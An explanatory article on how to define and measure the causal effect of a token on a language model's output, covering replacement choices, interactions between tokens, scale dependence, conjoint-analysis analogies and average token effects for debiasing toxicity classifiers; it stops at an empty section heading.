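# Causal effects of tokens on language model outputs when tokens interact

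## What does it mean for a token to cause a model's output?

The causal effect of a token on a language model's output is the difference between the model's output for a text that contains the token and its output for the same text with the token replaced. People who build or audit language models use such differences to explain why a model gave a particular answer. The idea comes from statistics, where researchers developed it to study the effects of drugs, school programs and job training. Applying it to text requires some choices that this definition leaves open.

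A token is the unit of text a language model reads and writes, a word or a piece of one. A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The model itself is a mathematical function whose parameters come out of training and then stay as they are. Its input is a sequence of tokens, and its output is a list of probabilities, one for each token in the vocabulary, for what comes next. To write more than one token, most systems pick one, append it to the input and run the function again. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, treats the probability of a whole response to a prompt $x$ as a product over these steps. For a response of three tokens $a$, $b$ and $c$ it comes to

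$$p(a,b,c\mid x)=p(a\mid x)\;p(b\mid x,a)\;p(c\mid x,a,b).$$

The tokens $a$ and $b$ are outputs of the model and also inputs to its later steps.

An effect is a change in some number, so an analyst has to reduce the output to a single number. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing a model's behavior to its internal parts, lists two examples: the probability of a target token and its logit, the raw score from which the model computes that probability. Other analysts use the logarithm of the probability, which turns the product above into a sum. *DeltaTrace* (2026), for instance, sums the log-probabilities of the tokens in a chosen stretch of a stored response. For a classifier, which sorts texts into classes, the number is usually the probability of one class, such as "positive review".

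### Two notations for one effect

An intervention sets part of the input to a chosen value and leaves the rest as it was. Each version of the input has a potential outcome, the output the model would give for that version. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, set out the framework that he credits to the statistician Donald Rubin. For a unit $u$ (a patient, a pupil or, here, a text) he defines the effect as the response under a treatment minus the response under a control. With $Y_u(1)$ for the output when the token is present and $Y_u(0)$ for the output when the replacement is there, the individual effect is

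$$Y_u(1)-Y_u(0).$$

Holland stresses that an effect is always relative to some other cause. The claim "this word lowered the score" is therefore incomplete unless we specify the alternative to that word.

The mean of the individual effects over a population of units is the average treatment effect, or ATE. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, who call it the average causal effect, give it in Rubin's notation and in that of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. With $A=1$ for the treatment and $A=0$ for the control, Rubin's form is on the left and Pearl's on the right:

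$$\mathbb{E}[Y(1)-Y(0)]\;=\;\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(A=1)]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(A=0)].$$

The expression $do(A=1)$ means that somebody sets $A$ to 1 and overrides whatever would normally have decided it, which for a token is the writer. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, treats this notation as equivalent to potential-outcome notation, so the probability of an outcome under $do(X=x)$ is the probability of the potential outcome $Y_x$.

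### Why a correlation is not an effect

Without the $do$, the formula becomes $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid A=1]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid A=0]$, which compares texts that happen to contain the token with texts that don't. The two groups also differ in many other ways. *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a classifier that scores the sentiment of news articles. A commentator who dislikes a politician uses hostile adjectives when writing about that politician, so articles with the politician's name also tend to contain those adjectives and get low scores. The difference between the two averages doesn't show whether the name or the adjectives lower the score.

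Holland works out the size of the error for the simple case in which the treatment shifts the outcome by the same amount $\tau$ in every unit:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid A=1]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid A=0]=\tau+\big\{\mathbb{E}[Y(0)\mid A=1]-\mathbb{E}[Y(0)\mid A=0]\big\}.$$

The term in braces is the difference that would remain if no text contained the token. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "superb" adds 0.10 to a classifier's positive score in every review. Reviews that contain the word average 0.80 and would average 0.70 without it, because their other words are also positive. Reviews that lack it average 0.40. The observed difference is then 0.40, of which 0.30 comes from the other words. Using more reviews would make the estimate of 0.40 more precise but would not remove this bias of 0.30.

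In *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax*, Amini, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) computed both quantities for Spanish text. Their main model was BERT, an earlier kind of language model that fills in blanks instead of continuing a text. BERT turns each word into a vector, and they measured how a noun's grammatical gender changes its vector. For the correlational estimate, they subtracted the average vector of the feminine nouns in the corpus from that of the masculine nouns. For the causal estimate, they rewrote each sentence into the opposite gender and averaged the differences within the pairs. The cosine similarity between the two estimates, where 1 means the same direction, was 0.80 for gender and 0.96 for number (singular versus plural). The causal estimate was also more stable across different collections of sentences.

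### Both outcomes are available

A doctor never sees such a pair of outcomes for one patient. *Problem of causal inference* gives the example of Joyce, a patient who lives another four years on the standard treatment. With the new surgery she would have died after one year, but nobody will ever learn that. Holland calls this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference: no one can observe both potential outcomes on the same unit. A randomized trial avoids the problem by estimating the average effect over many patients instead of the effect on Joyce.

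Holland also describes a situation in which the problem almost disappears. Someone who flicks a light switch can reasonably believe they have seen both outcomes, assuming that the response does not depend on when the test happens and that the first test does not alter the second. A language model with frozen parameters satisfies both assumptions about as well as anything can. The analyst runs it on the text with the token and again with the replacement, then subtracts one result from the other. Practical exceptions include tiny rounding differences and a company swapping the model behind its service between the two runs. Wang and colleagues list deterministic effects among the strong assumptions under which an individual effect becomes knowable, and this assumption is very nearly guaranteed for the probabilities that a fixed model computes.

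This convenience extends only to changes in the input. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) estimates how training on a text affects a model's ability to predict that text. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) estimates the effect of including a piece of a word in the tokenizer's vocabulary. One could loosely call the second a "token effect" too, but in both cases the missing outcome belongs to a model that nobody has trained, so we face Joyce's problem again.

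The hard part of defining an input token's effect is choosing which two texts to compare. Wang and colleagues describe a relevant condition from statistics, which is that the treatment must not have multiple versions. Their example of a violation is the effect on heart disease of obesity, defined as a body mass index above 30. People can get below 30 through exercise, surgery or a wasting illness, and there is little reason to expect these to affect the heart in the same way. A token's absence also has multiple versions. The token can be deleted, replaced with a mask symbol or replaced with another word, and the model may respond differently to each.

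### Three questions under one name

The right comparison depends on what the analyst wants to know, and the term "a token's effect" is used for the answers to at least three different questions. For example, someone who asks why a model rejected a particular job application wants the individual effect, which is the token's effect on that model's output for that text. Someone who asks whether the model generally marks down applications that contain a certain word wants the average effect over many texts.

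The average effect can be a poor guide to the effect in a single sentence. Holland warns that when effects vary a lot from unit to unit, the average may be irrelevant to a particular unit, however carefully it is estimated. The size of the mismatch has to be measured case by case. Amini and colleagues measured it in RoBERTa, a model closely related to BERT. They took the model's vector for a blanked-out word, shifted it by the average effect, and compared the resulting word predictions with those for the rewritten sentence. By their measure of distance between predictions, the shift closed between 56 and 86 percent of the gap, depending on the kind of word and on whether they changed gender or number. That is a respectable result for an average, but it leaves a good part of the effect in the individual sentence unexplained.

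The third question is whether the word would change what a human reader thinks of the applicant. Feder and colleagues note that causal models usually concern real-world outcomes like this, whereas an explanation of a model takes the model's own decision as the outcome. The Fundamental Problem applies in full to human readers, because a person who has read one version cannot read the other as if for the first time. A model's score can substitute for a reader's judgment only if there is separate evidence that the model responds as readers do.

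Researchers do not always claim a causal effect, even when they are describing only the model. *What Does the Caption Really Say?* (2026) replaces a word in an image caption with a made-up one and records how far a fixed model's image-text similarity score falls. The paper calls this swap an intervention in the sense of a controlled substitution, not a causal do-intervention. That is more cautious than necessary for a claim about the scoring model, because the experiment sets part of the input and observes the output. The caution is appropriate if the score is treated as a fact about the picture.

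### Four choices that fix the estimand

An estimand is the exact quantity that an estimate is meant to estimate. For a token $v$ it can take the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim Q}\big[f(c,v)-f(c,r)\big],$$

where $r$ is the replacement, $c$ the context (all the other tokens), $f$ the output measure and $Q$ the distribution of contexts. For a single text, $Q$ puts all its weight on that text. What the analyst holds fixed is less visible in the notation. It sits in the letter $c$, which is the same on both sides of the minus sign.

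The choice of replacement alone can change whether a token's measured effect is positive or negative. In an invented example, a classifier gives the sentence "The soup was barely warm." a positive score of 0.20.

| Replacement for "barely" | Text the classifier receives | Positive score | Effect of "barely" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (deletion) | The soup was warm. | 0.70 | −0.50 |
| A mask symbol (masking) | The soup was ▢ warm. | 0.55 | −0.35 |
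| "too" (substitution) | The soup was too warm. | 0.15 | +0.05 |

All three methods are legitimate. Deletion compares the original sentence with a plainer one that someone might well have written, but it also moves "warm" one position earlier. Masking keeps every other token in place, but the mask symbol is itself an input, and it rarely or never appeared in the ordinary text many models were trained on. Researchers call such inputs off-distribution. Substitution compares "barely" with only one alternative, and using "pleasantly" instead would have given a different number.

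Two analysts could both report that they masked a word and still have made different comparisons, because they may have replaced it with different tokens. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses a dedicated mask token, while acknowledging that every way of masking has its weakness. *DeltaTrace* instead fills the masked positions with the token that normally marks the end of a text.

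Changing one token while holding all the others fixed can make a sentence ungrammatical. To make the programmer in "el programador talentoso" a woman, Amini and colleagues have to write "la programadora talentosa", which changes all three words. If they changed only the noun, the Spanish would be ungrammatical, and the measured effect would combine the effect of the noun with the effect of the error. Their version therefore measures the effect of grammatical gender rather than the effect of one token.

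For generated text, we must also decide whether to hold the response fixed when the prompt changes. *DeltaTrace* keeps the stored response word for word, so it measures how much less likely that response becomes, not what the model would have written instead. The model's internal state, however, must be allowed to change with the input. For this reason, *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) uses separate names for editing the input and replacing internal states. Replacing the second mention of a name with a third name tests whether the output is sensitive to the repetition, but does not show where in the network the repetition matters.

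The choice of output measure can change how effects rank. A fall in probability from 0.50 to 0.40 is the same size as a fall from 0.11 to 0.01, but in natural logarithms the first is a fall of 0.22 and the second a fall of 2.40. What Nguyen calls an attribution contract states the question that an explanation answers. It specifies the target output, the generation process, the features eligible for credit, the score and what is held fixed. It has no separate entry for the replacement, though the soup example suggests that it should.

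The remaining choice is the distribution of contexts. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) defines an effect by requiring the rest of the text to follow the same distribution whether or not the attribute under study is present. An analyst can take that distribution from the whole corpus, which gives the average treatment effect (ATE), or only from texts that contain the attribute, which gives the average treatment effect on the treated (ATT). The ATT is often the safer target when some texts could hardly contain the attribute.

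If a token shifted the output by the same amount in every context, the choice of contexts would not matter. Holland calls this the constant-effect assumption and suggests partially checking it by dividing the population into groups and comparing their average effects. Amini and colleagues in effect ran that check when they repeated their paired estimate on sentences built from templates. The average effect had a low cosine similarity to the one from natural sentences. Some of this difference may come from the templates, which they machine-translated from English after adding "handsome" or "pretty" to force the gender. To the extent that the templates don't explain the difference, the assumption fails, and the effect of the same change depends on the surrounding sentence.

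## Does a token have one effect when tokens interact?

The word "bad" lowers the positive score that a sentiment classifier gives to most sentences, but it can raise the score of "The film was not bad". Suppose each of the last two words of that sentence is either present or masked, and a classifier gives the four versions these invented scores:

| | "bad" masked | "bad" present | Effect of "bad" |
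|---|---|---|---|
| "not" masked | 0.50 | 0.10 | −0.40 |
| "not" present | 0.40 | 0.70 | +0.30 |

Both rows use the same model, replacement and output measure. Only the context differs, and that changes the sign of the effect. Both numbers are correct, and there is no reason to choose one over the other as the effect of "bad".

### Counting outcomes and effects

Dasgupta, Pillai and Rubin (2012), in *Causal inference from $2^k$ factorial designs using the potential outcomes model*, extended Rubin's framework to factorial experiments, which vary several treatments at once. With $K$ treatments, each either on or off, every unit has $2^K$ potential outcomes. Similarly, a text of $n$ tokens, each present or replaced, has $2^n$ potential outcomes, and each token has $2^{n-1}$ effects, one for each setting of the other tokens. A text of 20 tokens has 1,048,576 potential outcomes and 524,288 effects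 per token. These counts assume that each token has one fixed replacement, just as Dasgupta and colleagues assume that no treatment has hidden versions.

These effects would all be equal if tokens did not interact. Zhao and Ding (2021), in *Regression-based causal inference with factorial experiments*, define the interaction of two treatments as

$$f(11)-f(10)-f(01)+f(00),$$

where here the first digit stands for "bad", the second for "not", and 1 means present. In the example this is $0.7-0.1-0.4+0.5=0.7$. It is the effect of "bad" with "not" present minus its effect with "not" masked. It is also the corresponding difference for "not", which lowers the score by 0.1 when "bad" is masked and raises it by 0.6 when "bad" is present. The interaction therefore belongs to the pair and not to either word.

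Adding both words to the masked sentence raises the score from 0.5 to 0.7. If their separate effects, −0.4 for "bad" and −0.1 for "not", were added together, the score would fall to 0.0. The interaction is the difference between the actual score and that one, 0.7 − 0.0 = 0.7.

For more than two tokens, Zhao and Ding repeat the subtraction. A three-way interaction is the two-way interaction with the third token present minus the two-way interaction with it absent, and the order in which the analyst takes up the tokens makes no difference. For a set $S$ of tokens the result is

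$$I(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}f(T),$$

where $f(T)$ is the output when the tokens in $T$ are present, the other tokens in $S$ are absent, and everything outside $S$ stays at a stated setting.

Higher-order terms matter because a third token can change how two others interact. "The film was not only bad" is a complaint, because "only" cancels the reversal that "not" would otherwise produce. Suppose that with "only" in the sentence, the score is 0.5 without "bad" and 0.1 with it, whether or not "not" is present. The interaction of "not" and "bad" is then 0 with "only" and 0.7 without it, so the three-way interaction is −0.7. An interaction between "not" and "bad" measured in one set of sentences may therefore not hold in another.

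Describing a model through interactions is shorter than listing its outcomes only if most of the interactions are close to zero. Dasgupta and colleagues count $2^K-1$ factorial effects for $K$ treatments, and together with the overall mean these contain exactly as much information as the $2^K$ outcomes.

### Main effects in field and clinical trials

Agricultural researchers ran factorial experiments as early as the 1840s, and the statistician Ronald Fisher recommended them in 1926. By 1935 statisticians were arguing about how to summarize the results. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues, 2026) traces the debate. Frank Yates, who built on Fisher's work, defined the main effect of a treatment as the equally weighted average of its separate effects. For "bad" that is $\tfrac12(-0.4+0.3)=-0.05$. He also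 halved the interaction, which makes it 0.35 in the example instead of 0.7.

Jerzy Neyman, another statistician, objected in 1935 that experimenters want to know the separate effects, which he called simple effects, and that a main effect may be quite different from them. Yates replied that nobody had claimed they were the same, and that only a factorial experiment can reveal an interaction. He later criticized experimenters who vary one factor and guess at the levels of the others.

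Neyman objected partly because separate effects and interactions are hard to detect in a small, noisy trial. That concern hardly applies to the probabilities of a fixed language model, but the rest of his objection does. A reader who sees a main effect of −0.05 could conclude that "bad" barely matters, although it moves the score by 0.3 or more in both versions of the sentence.

Walwyn and colleagues reanalyze a trial with much the same pattern. Smokers received text messages meant to strengthen their capability to stop smoking, their opportunity to stop, both or neither. After one month, 41 percent of those who had received neither kind reported that they had stopped, compared with 43 percent of those who had received either kind alone and 31 percent of those who had received both. Each kind of message has an effect of +2 percentage points without the other and −12 points with it. The interaction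 is −14 points, and the equally weighted main effect of each kind is −5 points. Only the interaction was statistically significant. The main effects do not reveal that the share who reported stopping was lower only when smokers received both kinds.

One number can describe a factor's effect when the factors don't interact. Walwyn and colleagues also describe a trial of streptokinase and aspirin in 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks. The drugs' effects on deaths appeared to be additive, so the researchers could use all the patients to estimate the effect of each drug. They had assumed when planning the trial that the drugs would not interact. An analyst of language has little reason to assume this about words in the same sentence, since the function of words such as "not", "hardly" and "unless" is to change what other words contribute.

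### The average depends on the company a token keeps

Equal weights are only one possibility. Zhao and Ding allow any weights that add up to one and call the result a general factorial effect. If "not" is present in a share $q$ of the contexts, the average effect of "bad" is

$$(1-q)(-0.4)+q(0.3)=-0.4+0.7q.$$

The average is negative when "not" is rare, zero at $q=4/7$ (about 57 percent), and positive above that. The slope of 0.7 is the interaction. Zhao and Ding show that, in general, with two treatments, changing the weights moves the main effect by the change in weight times the interaction.

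The average treatment effect (ATE) and the effect on the treated (ATT) can therefore differ for the same model. Suppose "not" occurs in 5 percent of the contexts in a collection but in 20 percent of those that contain "bad". The ATE of "bad" is then −0.365 and the ATT is −0.26. Both average the same two effects, but over different texts, so neither is a biased version of the other.

With three or more tokens, it is not enough to know how often each of the others occurs. Take the sentences with "only" again. The effect of "bad" is +0.3 when "not" is present without "only", and −0.4 in every other case. Let "not" and "only" each occur in half of the contexts:

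| How "not" and "only" occur | Share of contexts with "not" but without "only" | Average effect of "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Always together | 0 | −0.400 |
| Independently | 0.25 | −0.225 |
| Never together | 0.50 | −0.050 |

Each word is equally common in all three rows, but the average effect differs by a factor of eight. Zhao and Ding prove that if there is no three-way interaction, averaging the effect requires only the frequency of each single treatment. Otherwise the average also depends on how often the other tokens occur together, and words in real text rarely occur independently.

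An analyst can also pick a set of weights without noticing. Suppose the analyst fits a regression that predicts the score from the presence of "bad", the presence of "not" and the product of the two. If the analyst codes presence as 1 and absence as 0, the coefficient of "bad" is −0.4, its effect when "not" is absent. If the analyst codes them as +1 and −1, twice the coefficient is −0.05, the equally weighted average of the effects of "bad" with and without "not". Both regressions fit the four scores perfectly, and the analyst could report either number as the main effect of "bad".

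Leaving the product out of the regression makes the problem worse because, as Zhao and Ding show, the weights then depend on how many units the experiment has in each cell. For example, an experiment might have 40 percent of texts with neither word, 40 percent with only "bad", 18 percent with only "not" and 2 percent with both. "Not" is present in 20 percent of these texts, but by Zhao and Ding's formula the additive regression gives those contexts a weight of about 8 percent. It estimates the effect of "bad" as −0.34, whereas weighting the contexts by their share of the texts would give −0.26. A larger sample would not remove this difference.

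### What conjoint experiments add

Political scientists face the same choice of weights in conjoint experiments. These are surveys in which people compare profiles, for example of two candidates or two immigrants, whose attributes the researchers draw at random. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014), in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, introduced the quantity that most of these studies report, the average marginal component effect or AMCE. It is the average change in the probability that people choose a profile when one attribute $j$ changes from a baseline level $\ell_0$ to another level $\ell$. In the notation of *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) it comes to

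$$\sum_{a_{-j}}\pi(a_{-j})\,\big[\bar Y(\ell,a_{-j})-\bar Y(\ell_0,a_{-j})\big],$$

where $a_{-j}$ stands for the other attributes, $\pi$ for their joint distribution and $\bar Y$ for the average outcome across respondents. Put a token for $\ell$, its replacement for $\ell_0$ and the context for $a_{-j}$, and this is the average effect of a token. The resemblance is closest when a language model takes the survey itself. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) examines whether artificial agents can replace the human participants in conjoint experiments, and it too uses the AMCE as its main quantity.

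Researchers were slow to pay much attention to the distribution $\pi$. de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2022), in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, argue that the AMCE "critically relies upon the distribution of the other attributes". Yet according to Healthcare Economist (2025), a blog post of the same title about their work, nearly 90 percent of existing conjoint analyses use the uniform distribution, which gives every profile the same weight.

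The equivalent for text is to flip a coin for each word to decide whether to keep or mask it. This is easy to do and gives −0.05 in the two-word example, but most of the resulting texts are fragments that nobody would write. Conjoint researchers sometimes exclude combinations that make no sense. *Estimating Heterogeneous Causal Effects of High-Dimensional Treatments* (Goplerud, Imai and Pashley, 2022) reanalyzes an immigration survey whose designers ruled out doctors with less than two years of college. Such a rule makes the profiles more plausible, but it also changes the distribution over which the AMCE averages.

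The same survey shows how few of the possible combinations an experiment can test. Its nine attributes allow over 1.4 million profiles. The 1,407 respondents each compared five pairs, so together they saw at most 14,070 profiles, or about 1 percent. A text of only 21 tokens has even more versions, about two million. A random sample of profiles or texts is enough to estimate an average effect, but it leaves most individual effects unmeasured.

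An attribute's effect can also depend on how many attributes people see. Fu and Li (2025), in *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment*, predict that the effect shrinks or even reverses as researchers show more attributes, because people have limited attention and weigh each attribute differently depending on the others. Data from existing surveys and their own experiments supported the prediction. Their explanation concerns human attention and may not apply to language models, but the finding is still a reason to report text length with an average token effect, since length is part of the context distribution.

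The AMCE is still meaningful when attributes interact. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2023), in *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes*, defend it as a meaningful summary of voters' preferences for any distribution from which researchers draw the attributes. *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Elections*, another version of that work, equates it with the effect of an attribute on a candidate's expected vote share. A party that wants to know its vote share needs an average, even if attributes interact. Similarly, a company that wants to know how a word shifts the mean score of the reviews it receives needs the average effect over those reviews.

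A middle course is to fix the tokens that are likely to matter and average over the rest. *Prominence Perceptions as a Heuristic in Contexts of Low Information* (2023) does this for political candidates. It compares the average effect of a candidate's income level among well-known candidates with the same effect among little-known ones, and the difference is an average interaction. For "bad", the equivalent would be to average its effect separately over contexts with and without "not". The analyst has to think of each such token, and one who thought of "not" could still miss "only".

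### When effects cancel

At $q=4/7$ the average effect of "bad" is zero, although the word changes the score in every context. A reader who saw only the average would conclude that the classifier ignores the word. Exact cancellation is unlikely, but partial cancellation is easy to produce. Suppose an analyst inserts "not" into a set of sentences, half of them positive and half negative. A classifier that handles negation perfectly will lower the scores of the positive sentences and raise those of the negative ones, so the average effect of "not" will be near zero.

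The mean absolute change avoids this by dropping the signs before averaging:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim Q}\,\big|f(c,v)-f(c,r)\big|.$$

For "bad" at $q=4/7$, the mean absolute change is $\tfrac37(0.4)+\tfrac47(0.3)\approx0.34$. If the output is a yes-or-no decision, it is the share of contexts in which replacing the token flips the decision.

The mean absolute change measures how much the output responds to a token, but not the direction of the response. It would also be 0.34 if "bad" lowered the score by 0.34 in every context, with no interaction. It is therefore best to report it with the signed average. The two agree in size if the effect has the same sign in every context, so any gap between them means that the sign changes between contexts. The mean absolute change still depends on $Q$, though much less in this example, where it ranges from 0.4 when "not" is never present to 0.3 when it always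 is. If the output is randomly sampled text instead of a probability, two samples from the same prompt usually differ, so the measure would be above zero even for a token that has no effect.

Other summaries keep more of the detail than the mean does. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that researchers don't have to use the mean, and that the median or other quantiles of the individual effects may answer some questions better. At $q=4/7$, the mean effect of "bad" is 0, but the median effect is +0.3 because a small majority of contexts contain "not". The mean absolute change is 0.34.

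Conjoint researchers have also looked for measures in which opposite effects do not cancel. *Total Variation Floodgate for Variable Importance Inference in Classification* (2023) notes that the AMCE may fail to capture some interactions, and proposes measuring an attribute's importance with total variation, a distance between probability distributions. A distance is never negative, so effects in opposite directions cannot offset each other. Like the mean absolute change, this measure does not show whether an effect is positive or negative.

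### When one token makes another unnecessary

Interactions can also hide an effect whose sign never changes. In the prompt "Ana grew up in Lisbon, Portugal. Her first language is", either "Lisbon" or "Portugal" is enough to suggest the answer "Portuguese". Suppose a model gives "Portuguese" a probability of 0.95 with both words present, 0.93 with either one masked and 0.10 with both masked. Masking one word then lowers the probability by only 0.02, while masking both lowers it by 0.85.

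The leave-one-out effect of "Lisbon", the change in probability when only that token is removed from the full text, is $0.95-0.93=0.02$. The effect of "Portugal" is also 0.02. Both effects are small because the tokens are redundant, meaning that either one suffices for the output. An explanation that ranked the prompt's words by leave-one-out effect would put both near the bottom, although together they raise the probability by 0.85.

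The leave-one-out effects are not wrong. If somebody deleted "Lisbon" from this prompt, the answer would indeed hardly change. The mistake is to infer that the model does not use the word, because with "Portugal" masked the effect of "Lisbon" is 0.83. The interaction is $0.95-0.93-0.93+0.10=-0.81$, and for any two tokens the joint effect equals the sum of the leave-one-out effects minus the interaction:

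$$0.85=0.02+0.02-(-0.81).$$

Adding up leave-one-out effects can also overstate the joint effect. Suppose a different prompt contains two clues that help only when both are present, so that the probability of the answer is 0.95 with both and 0.10 with one or neither. Removing either clue lowers the probability by 0.85, so the two leave-one-out effects add up to 1.70. That is twice the joint effect, and a probability can't change by more than 1. The sum therefore overstates the joint effect of tokens that work only together and understates that of tokens that duplicate each other.

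Testing pairs of tokens does not fully solve the problem. If the prompt had also mentioned the Portuguese flag, an analyst who masked "Lisbon" and "Portugal" together might still have seen almost no change. To find a redundant set, the analyst has to mask all its tokens at once, which requires knowing or guessing which tokens belong to it. Researchers who disable parts of a network can have the same difficulty when another part performs the same function.

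Averaging over natural text raises the problem again, because the average effect depends on how people write as much as on the model. If "Portugal" is present in a share $q$ of the contexts of "Lisbon", the average effect of "Lisbon" in this example is $0.83-0.81q$. At $q=0.95$ this is about 0.06, while the same model would show an average effect of 0.83 on texts that never name the country.

One response is to divide the joint effect of 0.85 between the two words, as Shapley values do. Any such division requires an additional rule for sharing credit, because the four probabilities alone do not determine how much of the 0.85 is due to "Lisbon".

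### Interaction depends on the scale

Whether two tokens interact at all can depend on how the analyst measures the output. The log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 0 when $p$ is one half and negative when $p$ is smaller. Suppose the log-odds of some answer are −4 without tokens A and B, and that each token adds 2 regardless of the other:

| Tokens present | Log-odds | Probability | Log-probability |
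|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −4 | 0.018 | −4.018 |
| A only | −2 | 0.119 | −2.127 |
| B only | −2 | 0.119 | −2.127 |
| Both | 0 | 0.500 | −0.693 |
| **Interaction** | **0** | **+0.280** | **−0.457** |

All three columns describe the same four outputs on different scales. On the log-odds scale, the tokens do not interact. On the probability scale, they appear to strengthen each other, because the curve that converts log-odds to probability is flat near a probability of 0 and gets steeper towards one half, so the second token changes the probability more than the first. On the log-probability scale, they appear to weaken each other.

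So the claim that tokens interact is incomplete without a scale, and the right scale depends on the purpose. Probability is the scale to use for finding out how often the model will give a certain answer. Log-odds are a natural choice for testing whether the model adds up separate pieces of evidence.

A change of sign is more robust, because every increasing transformation preserves the order of the scores and so cannot remove it. "Bad" lowers the score without "not" and raises it with "not", and in log-odds these effects are −2.20 and +1.25. Walwyn and colleagues analyzed the smoking trial in log-odds and still found small positive separate effects and a negative combined effect.

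The sign of the average effect, however, can depend on whether the effect is measured in probability or log-odds. In log-odds, the average effect of "bad" is $-2.20+3.45q$, which is positive only when "not" is in more than about 64 percent of the contexts, compared with 57 percent for probability. If "not" is in 60 percent of them, "bad" raises the average probability by 0.02 but lowers the average log-odds by 0.13. Two analysts could then make correct calculations from the same model and texts but disagree about whether "bad" is a positive or a negative word for this classifier.

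Redundancy is an intermediate case. "Lisbon" adds 0.36 to the log-odds when "Portugal" is present and 4.78 when it is masked, so the redundancy remains on this scale. A scale that treated the step from 0.93 to 0.95 as equal to the step from 0.10 to 0.93 would remove it, but it is hard to think of a use for such a scale.

The size of an interaction also depends on the replacements. *Causal Interaction in Factorial Experiments* criticizes the conventional definition because the relative size of interactions between attributes with several levels changes with the baseline, and proposes a measure that avoids this problem. A word has far more possible replacements than a survey attribute has levels. Suppose the replacement for "not" is "very" instead of a mask, and the classifier gives 0.05 to "very bad" and 0.60 to "very" followed by a mask. The interaction of "not" and "bad" is then $0.70-0.05-0.40+0.60=0.85$,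 compared with 0.70 when the replacement for "not" was a mask.

### What has a definite value

Once the analyst chooses the replacement and the scale, the effect of a token in a specified context is a definite number. So is its average over a specified distribution of contexts, even if the analyst has to estimate it from a sample of texts. Interactions between tokens don't make either number less causal or less precise.

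When tokens interact, the effect of a token is not well defined without a context or a distribution of contexts. For "bad" it could be anywhere from −0.4 to +0.3, and more runs of the model would not narrow the range. The effect has a single meaning only in a model where the token does not interact with others. For example, some simple sentiment classifiers give each word a fixed weight, add up the weights of the words in the text and convert the sum to a probability. In such a classifier, the effect of "bad" on the log-odds equals its weight in every sentence. The classifier could not have produced the scores for "not bad", because "bad" would need a weight of −2.20 in one text and +1.25 in another.

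## Does averaging a token's effect over many sentences remove spurious correlations?

Averaging a token's effect over the sentences that contain it removes spurious correlations caused by the other words in those sentences, because the analyst compares each sentence with a copy that keeps those words. The average still includes any bias that the scoring model has learned.

Two papers used this average to make language models less toxic (rude, abusive or hateful). Developers often train a language model to avoid toxic text by scoring its output with a classifier. But words such as "female", "gay" and "Muslim" often occur in toxic sentences because they name the targets of abuse. A classifier can learn to treat the words themselves as toxic, and the language model then avoids mentioning these groups. *CFL* (Madhavan, Garg and colleagues, 2023) proposed average token effects as a remedy, and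 *Causal ATE Mitigates Unintended Bias in Controlled Text Generation* (Madhavan and Wadhawan, 2023) then gave a theoretical argument for it. The experiments are dated, since the largest language model they trained had 350 million parameters, but the questions they raise about average token effects don't depend on model size.

### Mask, fill and average

The CFL procedure has four steps. The analyst masks the token in a sentence, and a masked language model (one that fills in blanks, such as BERT) proposes replacements. A classifier scores the original sentence and the filled versions. The analyst then averages the differences over all sentences that contain the token:

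$$\mathrm{ATE}(t)=\mathbb{E}_{s\in D\,\mid\,t\in s}\Big[f(s)-\mathbb{E}_{t'}\big[f(s')\big]\Big].$$

Here $D$ is the collection of sentences, $f$ is the classifier's toxicity score, and $s'$ is the sentence $s$ with $t'$ in place of $t$. The masked model's probabilities determine the weight of each $t'$.

Madhavan and colleagues illustrate this with scores from Perspective API, a public service that rates the toxicity of text. "Gender1" stands for a gender word:

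| Text | Toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Gender1 people are stupid | 0.92 |
| ▢ people are stupid (mean of two fills) | 0.88 |
| Gender1 people are ▢ (mean of two fills) | 0.05 |

The effect of "stupid" is 0.92 − 0.05 = 0.87, and the effect of the gender word is 0.92 − 0.88 = 0.04. Both are individual effects from a single sentence, before averaging.

Both papers call the result an ATE, but the formula averages only over sentences in which the token occurs, so the result is the average treatment effect on the treated (ATT). The ATE of "stupid" would also require inserting the word into sentences that don't contain it, such as weather reports. *CausalSent* (2025), a method for estimating how a chosen word affects sentiment, distinguishes the two and uses ATT for this kind of comparison. The ATT is a sensible choice here because people really wrote the original sentences. However, it describes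 the effect only in those contexts, and a language model in training can put the token into new ones.

The insults that often surround the word "Muslim" are in both versions of each sentence, so they can't create a difference on their own. But suppose the classifier adds 0.30 to the score of any sentence with the word and nothing for the replacements. The average effect will be 0.30 however many sentences the analyst uses. That correctly describes the classifier, but not how offensive the word is. Madhavan and colleagues list this among their limitations, noting that hate-speech detectors overestimate toxicity in texts that mention minorities, and they don't claim to have eliminated the problem. Madhavan and Wadhawan concede the same in their limitations section, although elsewhere they call the causal approach "immune to spurious correlations".

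Madhavan and colleagues report small averages for group words. They used three versions of HateBERT, a BERT model with further training on abusive language, to score hate, abuse and offense. The highest of their 18 scores is 0.11, for "women" on hate, and "African" scores −0.09 on the same scale. These low scores could mean that the classifiers are nearly unbiased, or they could result from the choice of replacements, since a masked model often replaces one group word with another, as with "Gender2" in the example. If a classifier adds 0.30 for every religious group, replacing "Muslim" with "Christian" doesn't change the score, so the bias doesn't appear in the average.

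### The masked model's own influence

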